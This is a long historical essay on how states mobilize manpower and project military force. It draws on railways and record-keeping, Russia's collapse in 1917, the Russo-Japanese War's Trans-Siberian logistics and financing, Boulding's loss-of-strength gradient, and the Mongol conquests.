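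Good records also let a state raise a large army in wartime without feeding all of it in peacetime. If a government trains 250,000 men a year and keeps each for two years, it has 500,000 soldiers in peacetime. If it can recall each man for 15 years after he joined, it has up to 3.75 million trained men in a war. The continental powers used such systems in 1914.

The statistical evidence that record-keeping helps a state mobilize more of its people is thin. Onorato and colleagues used a national census as a measure of administrative capacity and found only weak results. But a census is a crude measure, since a government can count its people without being able to find a particular man ten years later.

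### Railways and the end of the mass army

Onorato and colleagues argue that railways did the most to increase how large armies could be, because armies supplied by rail no longer had to live off the land. They take the turning point to be 1859, when France moved and supplied troops by rail in Italy. After that, great powers at war had about 2 million more men under arms on average and mobilized a share of their population that was 2.1 percentage points higher, while no comparable rise followed the French Revolution of 1789.

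Onorato and colleagues also compared army size with the length of each country's railways. Every additional thousand kilometres of track went with about 44,000 more soldiers, or 32,000 to 35,000 once they allowed for population, income and other factors. This comparison could mislead, because states that wanted large armies might have built more railways to support them. In response, they cite research showing that governments expecting war tended to nationalize their railways rather than lengthen them. They also point out that between 1813 and 1917 the British army grew by 1,231 percent and the navy by only a little over 150 percent, which fits their argument because railways carry soldiers but not ships. But Britain also fought a much larger land war in 1917 than in 1813, which would have produced a similar difference.

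Railways explain the size of armies better than the share of the population mobilized. An extra 79,000 kilometres of track, a large difference within the sample, was associated with a rise of about 1.8 percentage points in that share, far less than France's rise from under 3 percent in 1812 to at least 13 percent in 1918. The association also weakens when Onorato and colleagues exclude both world wars. Railways probably made such high shares possible, but governments used that capacity only when they feared for their survival.

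The same study finds that mobilized shares fell by about 2 percentage points after 1970. Onorato and colleagues attribute this to missiles and other weapons that let a state strike accurately from far away with fewer soldiers. This part of their argument is weaker, as they partly acknowledge. Great powers have fought few wars since 1970, none of them against each other on the scale of the world wars, and the link between cruise missiles and smaller armies disappears when the world wars are left out. Nuclear weapons may have reduced mobilization as much by making such wars too dangerous to fight. Russia and Ukraine have each needed hundreds of thousands of soldiers since 2022 despite having precise missiles and drones.

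Large-scale mobilization has also returned to American planning. *What It Takes to Mobilize for War*, a paper from the Washington think tank AEI, quotes the 2026 National Defense Strategy's call for a national mobilization like those of the last century. The paper uses "mobilization readiness" to mean a country's ability to turn its resources into military power. This ability limits how large a country's forces can become and how fast they can grow.

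### Why the ceiling is lower in poor farming countries

A state can usually keep more of its people under arms for a summer than for several years. 1914-1918-online's *Organization of War Economies* notes that many Europeans in 1914 thought the war would end within two or three months. A country that expects a short war can take men from its farms, expecting to return them within a harvest or two. In a long war, those farms have to feed the army without them for years.

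VoxEU's *The role of economic factors*, which draws on work by the economic historians Stephen Broadberry and Mark Harrison, gives three reasons why poor countries contributed less of their output to the First World War. Their people needed much of that output to survive, their governments were not developed enough to collect the rest, and colonies were often far from the fighting. The Ottoman Empire, Bulgaria and the Hungarian half of Austria-Hungary weakened Germany's side in this way.

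Even in Russia, one of the world's main grain exporters before the war, agricultural output had fallen by a fifth by 1917. Russian villages had appeared to have far more workers than they needed. According to *The economics of the Great War*, a collection edited by Broadberry and Harrison, many people believed that the army could take 15 million men without seriously disrupting farming. The economic historian Andrei Markevich found that grain output fell most in the places that had lost the most men to the draft, which is good evidence that many of those men had not been surplus. The army also took horses, which villages needed for ploughing and for carting grain to the station.

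Peasants also had less reason to sell the grain they did grow. Factories had switched to making weapons, so there was little for villagers to buy, and rising prices made their money worth less every month. They were better off eating more of the grain, feeding more to their animals, or storing it until it would buy more.

This example, in which all the numbers except the fall in output are invented, shows how a modest fall in the harvest could cause a severe shortage in the towns. Before the war, the villages keep 75 of every 100 units of grain, the towns and the army use 15, and the country exports 10. During the war, the army takes a tenth of the villagers, who eat as much as they did before.

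| | Before the war | 1917, villagers eat as before | 1917, each villager keeps 5% more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Kept in the villages | 75 | 67.5 | 70.9 |
| Left for everyone else | 25 | 12.5 | 9.1 |
| Needed by towns and the army | 15 | 22.5 | 22.5 |

The harvest falls by a fifth, but the grain available outside the villages falls by half, or by almost two thirds if each villager keeps a little more. The need for that grain rises by half because the army has moved people from places that grow food to places that have to buy it. Stopping exports, as Russia largely did once the Ottoman Empire closed the Black Sea straits in 1914, frees 10 units of grain but does not close the gap.

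In late 1916 the government gave each province a quota of grain to deliver, but deliveries fell short. Overloaded railways also had trouble bringing food north to the cities. In March 1917, bread shortages in the capital, Petrograd, helped set off strikes and demonstrations. Soldiers of the garrison, many of them recent recruits, refused to suppress the crowds and joined them, and the tsar abdicated within days. The new government made grain a state monopoly but could not make the peasants sell enough. As the army's discipline broke down, many soldiers deserted, some to get a share of the land villagers were seizing. The Bolsheviks took power in November and made peace with Germany in March 1918.

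Defeats, inflation and distrust of the court contributed to Russia's collapse along with food shortages, and Germany also went hungry but did not break down until late 1918. But Russia broke first while keeping a much smaller share of its people under arms than Germany or France did, which suggests that it could not sustain as large a share. Britain could keep 9 percent under arms partly because it bought much of its food abroad, as long as ships could bring it. A poor state can also mobilize a large share of its people if it has enough help from abroad, as North Vietnam did.

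### Consent and coercion

People are more willing to serve a government in which they have a stake. Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017) reprints the summary of a paper by Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni, who argue that rulers with conscript armies had to win people over by providing more public services, taking less for themselves and trying to give the population a common identity. Onorato and colleagues find that democracies at war mobilized about 1.3 percentage points more of their people than other states, after controlling for income and railways. They also cite the argument that men accept a draft more readily if they believe everyone else will have to serve.

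Britain raised nearly 2.5 million volunteers before it introduced conscription in 1916. Voluntary enlistment was disorderly, however, because it took many miners and skilled workers whom war industry needed. Conscription let the government decide who should stay at home.

Forcing a draft on an unwilling population can tie up troops that a state needs elsewhere. In early 1793 an order to raise 300,000 men set off a revolt in the Vendée, in western France, and the republic had to send an army against its own citizens. In 1916 Russia tried to draft Central Asian Muslims, who had been exempt from military service, as labourers. They rebelled, and the government had to divert soldiers from the war to put down the revolt.

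But a government can mobilize quickly without elections if it has officials or party members in every village. Organski and Kugler's most striking example is China, which was exhausted by civil war in 1949 and within two years had fought the United States to a stalemate in Korea. Its population and productivity had barely changed, but its new government could reach the villages. Organski and Kugler caution that such a government need not be popular, since they measure what it collects, not what people think of it. China's new government may well have had support, though. Onorato and colleagues point out that the Communists had taken land and privileges from the landlords, so many peasants had their own reason to fight, besides being compelled by officials.

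## Getting force to the place of the fight: Japan against Russia, 1904–1905

At the beginning of 1904 Russia had about a million men in its standing army, but only about 100,000 of them were east of Lake Baikal, and they were scattered. Japan's peacetime army was about a fifth the size of Russia's. But its transports could reach Korea or southern Manchuria in a few days, while a Russian regiment from Europe needed more than a month to get there.

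Japan and Russia were competing for Korea and for Manchuria, a part of China that Russian troops had occupied since 1900. On 8 February 1904 Japanese torpedo boats attacked the Russian squadron at Port Arthur, a naval base in southern Manchuria. According to Far Outliers' *Trans-Siberian Railway to 1916* (2016), Japan chose to strike before Russia could close the gap in its railway at Lake Baikal. Japan won the major battles on land and at sea, and the two sides made peace in September 1905.

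| | Russia | Japan | Russia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | about 140 million | about 46 million | 3 to 1 |
| Standing army before the war | about 1 million | about 180,000 | 5 or 6 to 1 |
| Troops at Mukden, the largest battle | about 300,000 | about 250,000 | 1.2 to 1 |
| Share of the population at Mukden | 0.2% | 0.5% | |

Counts of the armies at Mukden differ by tens of thousands, but on these figures, Japan brought to the battlefield a share of its people two and a half times as large as Russia's. This cancelled most of Russia's advantage in population.

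### A single track across Asia

The Trans-Siberian Railway and its continuation through Manchuria ran for nearly 5,000 miles, almost all of it single track. Trains going in opposite directions could pass only at sidings, so the distance between sidings limited the traffic. If sidings are 24 miles apart and trains average 12 miles an hour, each train occupies a section for two hours, and at most six trains a day can run each way. Placing sidings every 8 miles raises the limit to 18. Russia added sidings along the whole line during the war.

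Lake Baikal interrupted the track. Engineers had considered a line around its southern end, estimated to cost 25 million roubles, but the government chose icebreaking ferries that could carry whole trains, at 15 million. The larger ferry could break ice 4 feet thick, but Cloman (1906), an American officer who had accompanied the Russian army, notes in *The Circum-Baikal Railroad* that the ice sometimes reached 10 feet. He thinks a proper study of the lake would have ruled out the ferries.

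When war began in midwinter, workers laid a railway across the ice of Lake Baikal in ten days. Pashkov (2021) recounts in *Organization and Some Results of the Work Baikal Ferry in 1904–1905* that the front wheels of a light old locomotive sank into the ice during a test. The crews then took the boilers off the heavier engines and moved each engine in two loads. Horses pulled the cars. In March, 65 locomotives and almost 2,400 cars crossed, while the soldiers marched some 30 miles over the ice in a day. Russia finished a line around the lake in late September 1904, and Cloman believes the Japanese had not expected Russia to finish it during the war.

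The lake was not the only bottleneck. Beyond it, the line through Manchuria could take only three military trains a day at first, and General Alexei Kuropatkin, the Russian commander there, blamed a shortage of cars and engines. Cloman disagrees and says that rolling stock never caused delays. His own figures suggest that Kuropatkin was right about the first months. A train needed 30 to 40 days to get from Moscow to the army and about as long to return, so the number of cars required was

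trains a day × cars per train × days for the round trip.

Running four 28-car trains a day, with each round trip taking 70 days, would have required about 7,800 cars. The Siberian line had 5,317 freight cars when the war began, enough for fewer than three such trains a day. Cloman's judgement fits the later months better, since Russia had moved nearly 27,000 more freight cars to the line by January 1905.

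### How many men a month

Reports of the railway's capacity disagree partly because they count different trains. Pashkov gives timetables for all traffic, which rose from 9 trains a day each way in April 1904 to 12 in July, 16.5 in September and 20 in August 1905. Many of these trains carried coal, firewood, passengers or the wounded. In March 1905, only 9 of the 17 daily trains were military.

A military train usually had 25 to 30 cars. A unit might need 14 of them for its horses, guns and wagons, leaving about 14 for soldiers. At 40 men to a freight car, such a train carried about 560 men.

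| | Troop trains a day | Men a month |
|---|---|---|
| February 1904 (three military trains, one of them for stores) | 2 | 34,000 |
| November 1904 | 5.5 | 92,000 |
| March 1905 (if every military train carried troops) | 9 | 151,000 |

As a rough check, Pashkov's records show that boats carried 621,400 people, mostly soldiers, across Lake Baikal in 1904, or about 70,000 a month over a nine-month season. That falls between the first two estimates, although it includes railway workers and people travelling home. Complete units arrived more slowly. In the year before Mukden, the railway brought eight army corps and a few smaller formations, probably under 300,000 men.

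Many of the Russian troops who reached Manchuria only made up for losses. Between mid-May and mid-October 1904 the army there lost more than 100,000 men killed, wounded or sick. Its existing units received 21,000 replacements, so they shrank while the government kept sending new corps.

Kuropatkin claimed that one more military train a day would have given him two more corps at Liaoyang, where he lost a large battle around the beginning of September 1904. An extra train every day for 200 days could have carried about 112,000 men, enough for two corps. It is less certain that they would have won the battle, because he already had at least 150,000 men there against about 125,000 Japanese. He also had a motive to blame the railway for his defeat.

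### Supplying an army by sea

Japan's supply line was short, but it crossed water, so its army depended on its navy. The Japanese attack on Port Arthur damaged some of Russia's best ships, and the base had no dock large enough to repair them quickly. The Russian squadron there did little to interfere while three Japanese armies landed on the nearby Liaodong peninsula and another advanced from Korea. In 1903, Russian naval planners had declared such landings not feasible because they assumed their fleet could not lose.

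Control of the sea also let Japan import arms and materials from Europe and America. A Japanese army besieged Port Arthur for months and suffered about 60,000 casualties before the garrison surrendered in January 1905. That army then marched north in time to fight at Mukden.

Russia had sent a second fleet from the Baltic in October 1904. It steamed more than 16,000 miles without a base of its own on the way, and carried too little ammunition for the crews to practise properly. After that voyage the ships were in poor condition to fight. In May 1905 the Japanese fleet met them in the Tsushima strait, between Korea and Japan, and sank or captured 30 of the 47 vessels.

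### The loss-of-strength gradient

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Boulding proposed a general rule for the effect of distance, which he called the loss-of-strength gradient. Pickering (2012), in *Proximity, maps and conflict*, quotes his summary: "the further, the weaker". A state is strongest at home and loses strength with each additional mile. In the simplest version, its strength at distance x is

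S(x) = H − c × x,

where H is its strength at home and c the strength it loses per unit of distance. An article in Military Strategy Magazine draws out a consequence: two states with very unequal total strength can be equally strong at some particular place.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Russia has a strength of 300 at home and Japan has 100. Russia loses 30 for every thousand kilometres its forces travel by railway, and Japan loses 20 for every thousand kilometres by sea. At a battlefield 8,000 kilometres from the centre of Russia and 1,500 from Japan, Russia has 60 left and Japan has 70. If Russia improves its railway until it loses only 20 per thousand kilometres, it has 140 left, twice as much as Japan. A government can therefore change how much strength it loses with distance without changing its population or moving the war.

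Boulding's rule leaves out time, which mattered a great deal in Manchuria. If it has enough cars, a longer railway with the same number of trains a day delivers the same number of men each month, but each man arrives later. Russia's disadvantage was therefore largest at the start of the war and shrank as its men accumulated at the end of the line.

Distance is also hard to define. Pickering compares ten measures, including the shortest gap between two states and the distance from one state's capital to the other's border, and advises researchers to choose the one that suits their hypothesis. The shortest gap between Japan and Russia, from Japan to Russian Sakhalin, was only about 40 kilometres, but this is almost no help in judging how hard it was to move an army from Moscow to Mukden.

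*Power, Parity, and Place* (2025), an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, argues that research on relative power has gone wrong by neglecting Boulding's gradient. The article is about whether equal or unequal power makes military disputes more likely, not who wins them. The Russo-Japanese War shows why including the gradient could matter. Japan attacked a state that was much stronger by national totals, but in Manchuria the two were close to equal, and Japan had the advantage at first. A statistical test that uses only the totals would count this war as evidence that unequal states fight. Hegre's *Gravitating toward War* (2008) combines size and distance in a "gravity model", in which large states close to each other are the most likely to fight, and finds this relationship stronger than any other in statistical work on pairs of states.

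### What Japan had built since 1868

In 1860 Japan had no national army and only a handful of modern ships, so a short supply line would have been of little use to it. In 1868 a group of samurai overthrew the shogun in the name of the young emperor Meiji. Within three years the new government had abolished the domains, whose lords had collected their own taxes and kept their own soldiers. In 1873 it introduced a national land tax of 3 percent of each plot's value, payable in cash. Unlike the Qing, it resurveyed the land to set the tax.

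Conscription also began in 1873. At first many families avoided it through exemptions, but the government gradually removed most of these. By 1904 conscripts served three years and then passed into the reserve, so Japan could expand its army quickly. It called up about a million men during the war, slightly over 2 percent of its population, an unremarkable share by First World War standards.

Japan's government made elementary schooling compulsory in 1872, and by 1904 more than 90 percent of children were enrolled. In Russia, the 1897 census found that only about a fifth of the population could read. Literate recruits could follow written orders and learn to use maps, and the army had more men it could train as sergeants.

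Japan set up a general staff in 1878 and increasingly modelled it on Germany's. Jakob Meckel, a Prussian major who taught at the Japanese staff college from 1885 to 1888, trained officers to plan marches, railway movements and supplies before a war began. The navy bought all six of its modern battleships from Britain because Japanese yards could not yet build them. Much of the money for expanding the fleet came from an indemnity that China paid after losing a war to Japan in 1894–1895.

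### Borrowing in London and New York

The war cost Japan about 1.7 billion yen, more than six times the government's normal annual revenue. Japan paid partly with new taxes and domestic loans, but foreign lenders covered about 40 percent. Between May 1904 and July 1905, Takahashi Korekiyo, the deputy governor of the Bank of Japan, arranged four bond issues with a total face value of £82 million. Investors in London and New York bought most of the bonds. The loans supplied foreign currency for imports, which higher taxes on Japanese farmers could not have done directly.

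Japan offered 6 percent on the first two issues and, after taking Port Arthur, 4.5 percent on the last two. Interest on all four came to about £4 million a year, roughly 15 percent of the government's prewar revenue. Unlike Holland, Japan borrowed most cheaply from foreigners, who could stop lending if Japan began to lose. Russia also depended on foreign lenders, and French bankers broke off talks about a new loan after Russia's defeat at Mukden.

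### Why more Russian troops did not win

The railway explains Russia's early defeats on land better than the defeats at Liaoyang and Mukden, where Russia had more troops. How each side used its forces and the quality of the soldiers must account for much of those later defeats. This explanation need not be circular, because there is some evidence from before the war that the Japanese army was good. Kuropatkin visited Japan as Russia's war minister in 1903 and, by his own later account, reported that its army was fully the equal of European ones. He rated it less highly in attack than in defence, which the war did not bear out.

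Russia also sent many of its weaker troops. It feared a war in Europe and needed soldiers to keep order at home, so it left its strongest garrison, in Warsaw, almost untouched. Japan had less to fear from other powers because Britain had promised in 1902 to fight alongside it if a second country joined a war against it. Many of the men Russia did send were older reservists who had never used the army's current rifle. They travelled for up to 40 days in freight cars, separately from their officers, and some went straight from the train into battle.

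Slow delivery lowered the quality of Russia's army as well as its size. At Mukden, in February and March 1905, the Russian commander, Kuropatkin, was short of more than 60 battalions, partly because the railway had stopped bringing troops for over a month to clear a backlog of supplies. The Japanese threatened to surround him, and he retreated. Russia suffered about 90,000 casualties and Japan about 75,000.

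### Did any measure favour Japan?

The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated output per head in 1900 at about $1,180 in Japan and $1,240 in the territory that later became the Soviet Union, in 1990 dollars. That territory excludes Russian Poland, so the table slightly understates Russia's size. The figure for surplus domestic product is based on an assumed subsistence cost of $400 a head.

| Measure | Russia's lead over Japan in 1900 |
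|---|---|
| Population | 2.8 to 1 |
| GDP | 3.0 to 1 |
| Surplus domestic product | 3.0 to 1 |
| GDP × GDP per head | 3.1 to 1 |

Every one of these measures wrongly predicts a Russian victory, including Beckley's proxy for net resources. Japan would have needed about 1.7 times Russia's output per head to match it on that proxy. Output estimates for this period are uncertain, but hardly by that much. Russia and Japan were about equally poor, so deducting subsistence needs barely changes the comparison.

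Mearsheimer blames Russia's defeat on its lack of latent power, but Japan had even less by his measure, since Russia made more than twenty times as much steel. The war's location and start date, which national totals leave out, are more useful for explaining the result.

### If the war had gone on

Japan was close to exhaustion when it stopped fighting. It had few trained reserves left after Mukden and was filling its ranks with recruits due to serve in 1906. The Russian army at the front almost doubled between Mukden and the peace, and Russia had about a million men in the Far East. Kuropatkin insisted that Russia would have won if the war had continued, and Pashkov argues that the Japanese offensive had run out of strength a year after the war began.

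The peace terms reflected this balance. Russia gave up Port Arthur, the southern part of its Manchurian railway and the southern half of Sakhalin, and accepted Japan's dominance in Korea, but refused to pay an indemnity. Japan had to repay its war loans itself, and crowds in Tokyo rioted when they learned the terms.

A longer war would probably have favoured Russia on land, though by less than its million men might suggest. In November 1904 Kuropatkin calculated that food and fodder for his army took 5 trains a day. An army twice that size would have needed about 10 of the roughly 12 military trains the line could run each day, and the surrounding country had little food left to take. Russia could have kept its large army in Manchuria fed, but would have struggled to enlarge it further or supply it during a long advance. Without a fleet, it also could not have invaded Japan.

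The tsar also could not count on keeping the trains running. In January 1905 troops in St Petersburg fired on a workers' march, and strikes, peasant revolts and mutinies spread through the empire. A general strike stopped most of Russia's railways in October, about a month after the peace. That winter, strikers and mutinous soldiers held several stations on the Trans-Siberian, the line the army in Manchuria would have needed for supplies if the war had continued.

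## Organization, mobility and the use of conquered peoples: the Mongol conquests

Mongol armies crossed much of Asia on ponies that lived on grass, whereas the Russian army in Manchuria seven centuries later needed five trains a day for its food and fodder. Chinggis (Genghis) Khan united the tribes of Mongolia in 1206 and invaded northern China in 1211. By 1279 his grandson Kublai ruled all of China, and other descendants ruled Persia, Central Asia and the Russian steppe.

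Nobody counted the Mongols at the time. In *Mongol Warfare and the Creation of the Mongol Empire*, the historian Smith uses the army units named in a Mongol chronicle to estimate that Chinggis had about 105,000 soldiers in 1211, and assumes that these were all the able-bodied men. He infers a population of roughly 700,000, although his assumption that the men made up a fifth of the people gives only 525,000. FutureLearn puts the population Chinggis ruled in 1206 at "hardly a million".

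Tax registers suggest that the Jin dynasty ruled about 50 million people in northern China and the Song dynasty about 60 million in the south, but the registers missed many households. No census survives for the Khwarazmian Empire, which covered much of Iran and Central Asia. A common guess is 5 million, but the true figure could be several times that.

Bright (2003), in *The Mongols 1206-1259*, compares 100,000 Mongol soldiers with a nation of 100 million. This exaggerates how outnumbered the Mongols were, because it counts only soldiers on one side and the whole population on the other. It also treats the Jin and the Song as one nation, though they were enemies. The Jin attacked the Song in 1217, and Song troops helped the Mongols destroy the Jin in 1234.

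### An army of nearly every man

A farming state that sent all its men to war would soon starve, but a herding society could spare all of its men. According to Smith, Mongol women drove the carts, milked the cows, made felt and traded, while the men looked after the horses, made bows and saddles, and hunted. In most major wars the families stayed at home with the sheep and cattle, which kept producing food while the men were away.

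According to Seshat, a database on past societies, all Mongol men under 60 had to serve and bring their own horses and equipment. Chinggis could therefore raise his first army without a tax administration. He had 10 to 20 percent of his people under arms, depending on the population estimate, a range that includes France's share in 1918. His soldiers had ridden and shot since childhood. Their great hunts, in which riders formed a wide ring and slowly closed it around the game, trained them to surround an enemy.

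The table compares the Mongols with the Jin. The battle figures, from *The Mongol Army* (1943), and the size of the Jin army are only estimates.

| | Jin | Mongols | Jin advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | about 50 million | about 700,000 | 70 to 1 |
| Soldiers | about 500,000 | about 105,000 | 5 to 1 |
| Troops in one large battle | perhaps 150,000 | at most 65,000 | 2.3 to 1 |

The Mongols mobilized a larger share of their population than the Jin did, which removed most of the Jin's advantage in numbers before any fighting began. The Jin also had to garrison their cities and frontiers, including the Song border, so they could bring only part of their army to any battle.

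### Five ponies for each soldier

A Mongol pony weighed about 600 pounds and could regularly carry only about 100 pounds. In *Hülegü Moves West*, Smith (2007) explains that the Mongols overloaded each pony for one day and then rested it for several, so each soldier needed five. The ponies covered about 16 miles a day by walking for four hours, and they grazed for much of the remaining time. The army that invaded Russia in 1236 kept up roughly this pace for 3,000 miles.

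Good infantry could also march 16 miles in a day, but not for six months without a supply train. Larger horses needed grain, whereas the ponies lived on what they found on the steppe and ate snow when the water froze. The soldiers could also eat the ponies. *Mongol Warfare and the Creation of the Mongol Empire* estimates that one pony could feed 200 men for a day. At that rate, 10,000 soldiers with 50,000 ponies could live on pony meat alone for 100 days and use only a tenth of their herd.

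Mongol armies depended on grass to feed their horses, and when equipped to take cities they gave up much of the mobility that made them dangerous in open country. When Chinggis's grandson Hülegü marched from Mongolia to Baghdad in the 1250s, he averaged only about 4 miles a day, including long halts. He brought Chinese artillerymen, probably in ox-wagons, and stopped repeatedly to collect troops and supplies. During one siege, his generals complained that the horses were thin and that fodder had to come from distant provinces.

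### Mixed units and divided enemies

Chinggis organized his men in units of ten, a hundred, a thousand and ten thousand (a tümen). Steppe peoples had used decimal units for centuries, but he broke up most of the tribes he had defeated and spread their men among units under commanders he chose, leaving beaten chiefs without armies to lead in revolt. Tribes that had joined him willingly often stayed together.

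Harsh discipline probably mattered less than this reorganization, since the Jin were at least as harsh. *The Mongol Army* cites a twelfth-century Jin rule that if the leader of a five-man unit died in battle, the army beheaded the other four.

Mongol armies usually invaded in several columns, which followed an agreed timetable and kept in touch through scouts. May explains in *The Chinggis Exchange* that they tried to destroy enemy field armies before besieging the main cities. In 1211 Chinggis waited three months on the open plains north of the Great Wall for the Jin to come out and fight. When they did not, he moved on and won three large battles near the mountain passes into China.

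When the Mongols invaded in 1219, the Khwarazmian ruler avoided a field battle and spread his troops among his cities. He may have feared that a general with one large army would overthrow him. If a ruler puts 20,000 soldiers in each of ten cities, an attacker with 100,000 men has half as many soldiers in all but can outnumber the defenders of any one city five to one. The Mongols took the smaller towns first, so refugees crowded into the larger cities, where they used up food and spread fear.

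### How the army grew

The Mongols were poor at sieges at first. In 1209–1210 they diverted a river to flood the capital of the Tanguts, a people in north-western China, and nearly drowned themselves, as May recounts in *Military Integration in Mongol Warfare*. Engineers from the Jin empire then taught them to build and operate catapults. Some were prisoners, and others volunteered because they disliked Jin rule.

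Whole peoples also changed sides. The Khitans, whom the Jin had conquered a century earlier, rebelled in Manchuria, and their leader submitted to the Mongols early in 1212. The historian Vasily Barthold thought that no more than 70,000 Mongols fought in the Khwarazmian war and that subject peoples supplied the rest of the army. The Mongols also drove captives ahead of them to fill in moats and shield Mongol troops from arrows.

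Conquered peoples also supplied administrators. Uighurs from Central Asia gave the Mongols a script and many of their first scribes. Around 1230 Yelü Chucai, a Khitan who had served the Jin, persuaded Chinggis's successor Ögedei to tax the farmers of northern China instead of turning their land into pasture. He promised 500,000 ounces of silver a year, along with grain and silk, and soon delivered them.

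An invader's army grows as long as it gains more recruits from each victory than it loses to casualties and garrisons. In an invented example, an army of 100,000 attacks ten provinces, each of which has 60,000 soldiers and fights alone. The invader loses 10,000 men in each victory and leaves another 5,000 behind as a garrison.

| Provinces defeated | Field army without recruits | Field army with 20,000 recruits from each province |
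|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 55,000 | 115,000 |
| 10 | not reached | 150,000 |

After three victories, the invader is weaker than its next opponent unless it recruits from the peoples it conquers. With those recruits, it defeats 600,000 soldiers and ends up with a larger army than it began with. It still has to win the first battles with its own men, and it loses if the provinces combine against it or the recruits desert.

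Hülegü's army grew in this way without always having to fight first. Smith estimates that it left Mongolia with about 22,000 men and had five tümens, nominally 50,000 men, when it entered Iran. Local rulers there brought more. The caliph of Baghdad warned Hülegü that all of Islam would rise against him, but many Muslim princes joined the Mongols instead. *The Mongol Transformation of Afro-Eurasia*, a textbook chapter, puts Hülegü's army at Baghdad in 1258 at 200,000 men, against 10,000 horsemen. The 200,000 figure may be inflated, but the Mongols were clearly not outnumbered.

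A conqueror does not gain everyone his enemy once ruled. The Jin had registered more than 8 million households in 1207, but Mongol officials in the 1230s found fewer than 2 million. War and famine had killed many of the missing people, while others had fled or belonged to Mongol nobles who kept them off the registers.

### Four decades against the Song

The Mongols and the Song were at war from 1235, the year after the Jin fell, until 1279. Mountains and flooded rice fields slowed the Mongol cavalry, and humidity weakened their bows. The Song could supply besieged cities by river, and at first the Mongols had no fleet to stop them.

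The Song had many soldiers but few horses, perhaps two for every ten cavalrymen. Hanson (2004), in *The Mongol Siege of Xiangyang and Fan-ch'eng and the Song military*, describes how the court hired more infantry to compensate. He thinks this strained the budget without improving the army much. The extra men were more useful behind walls, where they didn't need to catch horsemen.

Chinggis's grandson Möngke, who became Great Khan in 1251, planned a campaign against the Song with 90 tümens, or 900,000 men on paper. Smith assumes 24 tümens were Mongol and 66 were Chinese, Tangut, Jurchen and Korean, which would make the army almost three-quarters foreign. His Mongol figure seems high because it requires the Mongol population to have at least doubled in about 50 years. Möngke died in 1259 while besieging a hill fortress in Sichuan, and Kublai then had to fight a brother for the throne until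 1264.

The decisive siege began in 1268 at Xiangyang and Fancheng, cities on opposite banks of the Han River, which leads to the Yangzi. The Mongol commander, Aju, told Kublai that his cavalry was unsuited to the siege and asked for Chinese infantry. Liu Zheng, a Song general who had defected, advised the Mongols to build a river fleet. Their Chinese troops built 500 boats, and forts along the river helped block supplies. HistoryNet reports that Kublai eventually ordered 5,000 warships and used Chinese defectors to train 70,000 Mongols as sailors and marines. Many of those men were probably Chinese, because 70,000 would have been a large share of Mongolia's adult men.

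The Song sent one relief force after another. In 1269 a fleet of 3,000 boats attacked a Mongol fort and failed. In 1270 the defenders sent 10,000 men out of the city and lost heavily. In 1272, 3,000 men broke through, but the Mongols destroyed most of them when they tried to leave. Kublai then brought in two engineers from the Middle East, who built catapults that used a falling weight to throw stones of about 75 kilograms. Fancheng fell within days in early 1273. The commander of Xiangyang then surrendered in return for a post under Kublai, and he later helped persuade other Song commanders to change sides.

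Aju's fleet landed infantry and then cavalry on the banks of the Yangzi in 1275. The Song capital surrendered the next year. A northern Chinese general, Zhang Hongfan, commanded the fleet that destroyed the last Song forces at sea in 1279.

By 1268 Kublai ruled perhaps 10 to 20 million people in northern China. The Song had about three to six times as many people as that, compared with sixty or more times as many as Mongolia alone. The Mongols had added to their population by conquest, much as Britain did in India, so their population in 1211 is a poor guide to the war they won in 1279. The Song's remaining advantage in numbers, together with its rivers and walls, helps explain why the war took so long. Mongol succession disputes also gave the Song years of relief.

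### Where the method failed

In 1260 Hülegü withdrew most of his army from Syria after Möngke's death, leaving perhaps 10,000 to 20,000 men. The Mamluks, slave soldiers who had seized power in Egypt, defeated them at Ain Jalut with an army at least as large. Many Mamluks were Kipchak Turks sold into slavery as a result of the Mongol conquests, so Egypt, like the Mongols, had gained soldiers from a defeated steppe people. The Mamluks wore heavier armour than most Mongols and fought better at close quarters. Later that year, according to *Mongol Warfare and the Creation of the Mongol Empire*, about 1,400 Syrians defeated some 6,000 Mongols near Homs.

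The Mongols could not have held Syria through numbers alone. In 1299 the Mongol ruler of Persia called up 100,000 men, half his army, with five horses each. He won a battle and occupied Damascus, but his main army left within months. Syria probably didn't have enough grass for half a million horses.

Kublai relied on conquered Koreans and Chinese for the ships, the crews and much of the infantry in his invasions of Japan in 1274 and 1281. The second fleet reportedly had 4,400 vessels, but a typhoon wrecked it after the Japanese had kept the invaders from gaining a secure foothold. The Mongols never held enough land in Japan to find recruits, food or pasture there, so every replacement had to come by sea.

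In Vietnam, Kublai's forces won battles and took cities in the 1280s, but heat, disease and resistance repeatedly forced them to withdraw. The northern kingdom, Dai Viet, had a few million people, while Kublai by then ruled more than 60 million. Population was as poor a guide to the result here as it had been in 1211, when the Mongols had the smaller population.

### Horses, rain, leaders and disunity

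Pederson, Hessl and colleagues (2014), in *Pluvials, droughts, the Mongol Empire, and modern Mongolia*, propose that good weather helped the Mongols expand. They used tree rings from central Mongolia to estimate how wet each year was over a 1,112-year period. Every year from 1211 to 1225 was wetter than average, a run unmatched in the record. More rain means more grass, which could have fed more horses and allowed larger armies and courts to gather in one place. In a computer model of herding households, described in *Modeling environmental variability and network formation among pastoral nomadic households*, good pasture also makes large, stable alliances more likely.

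The timing is a problem for the climate theory, because Chinggis had united Mongolia five years before the wet period began. Pederson and colleagues suggest that a drought in the 1180s had worsened the tribal wars from which he emerged. But if drought explains his rise and rain explains his conquests, the theory is hard to test against the weather. *Drought facilitated the westward expansion of the Mongol Empire in the 1230s* finds dry conditions on the Mongolian plateau from 1218 to 1260, which conflicts with the tree rings for the years before 1226. Hessl herself told Scientific American, in *Rise of Genghis Khan Linked to Unusual Rains in Mongolia*, that climate "certainly wasn't the only thing shaping events".

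Horses explain how the Mongols could beat larger armies in open country, but not why they conquered southern China when earlier steppe peoples with similar ponies had not. Chinggis's leadership better explains the unity of his army, but he died in 1227, seven years before the Jin fell and 52 before the end of the Song. His successors' victories must have owed much to the organization he left them.

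The war against the Song is the best evidence for the importance of absorbing other peoples. The Mongols had excellent cavalry and capable generals throughout, yet they made slow progress until they had a river fleet and enough Chinese infantry to besiege Xiangyang. Kublai's victory over his brother in 1264 also freed troops for the south, so the fleet only partly explains the faster progress.

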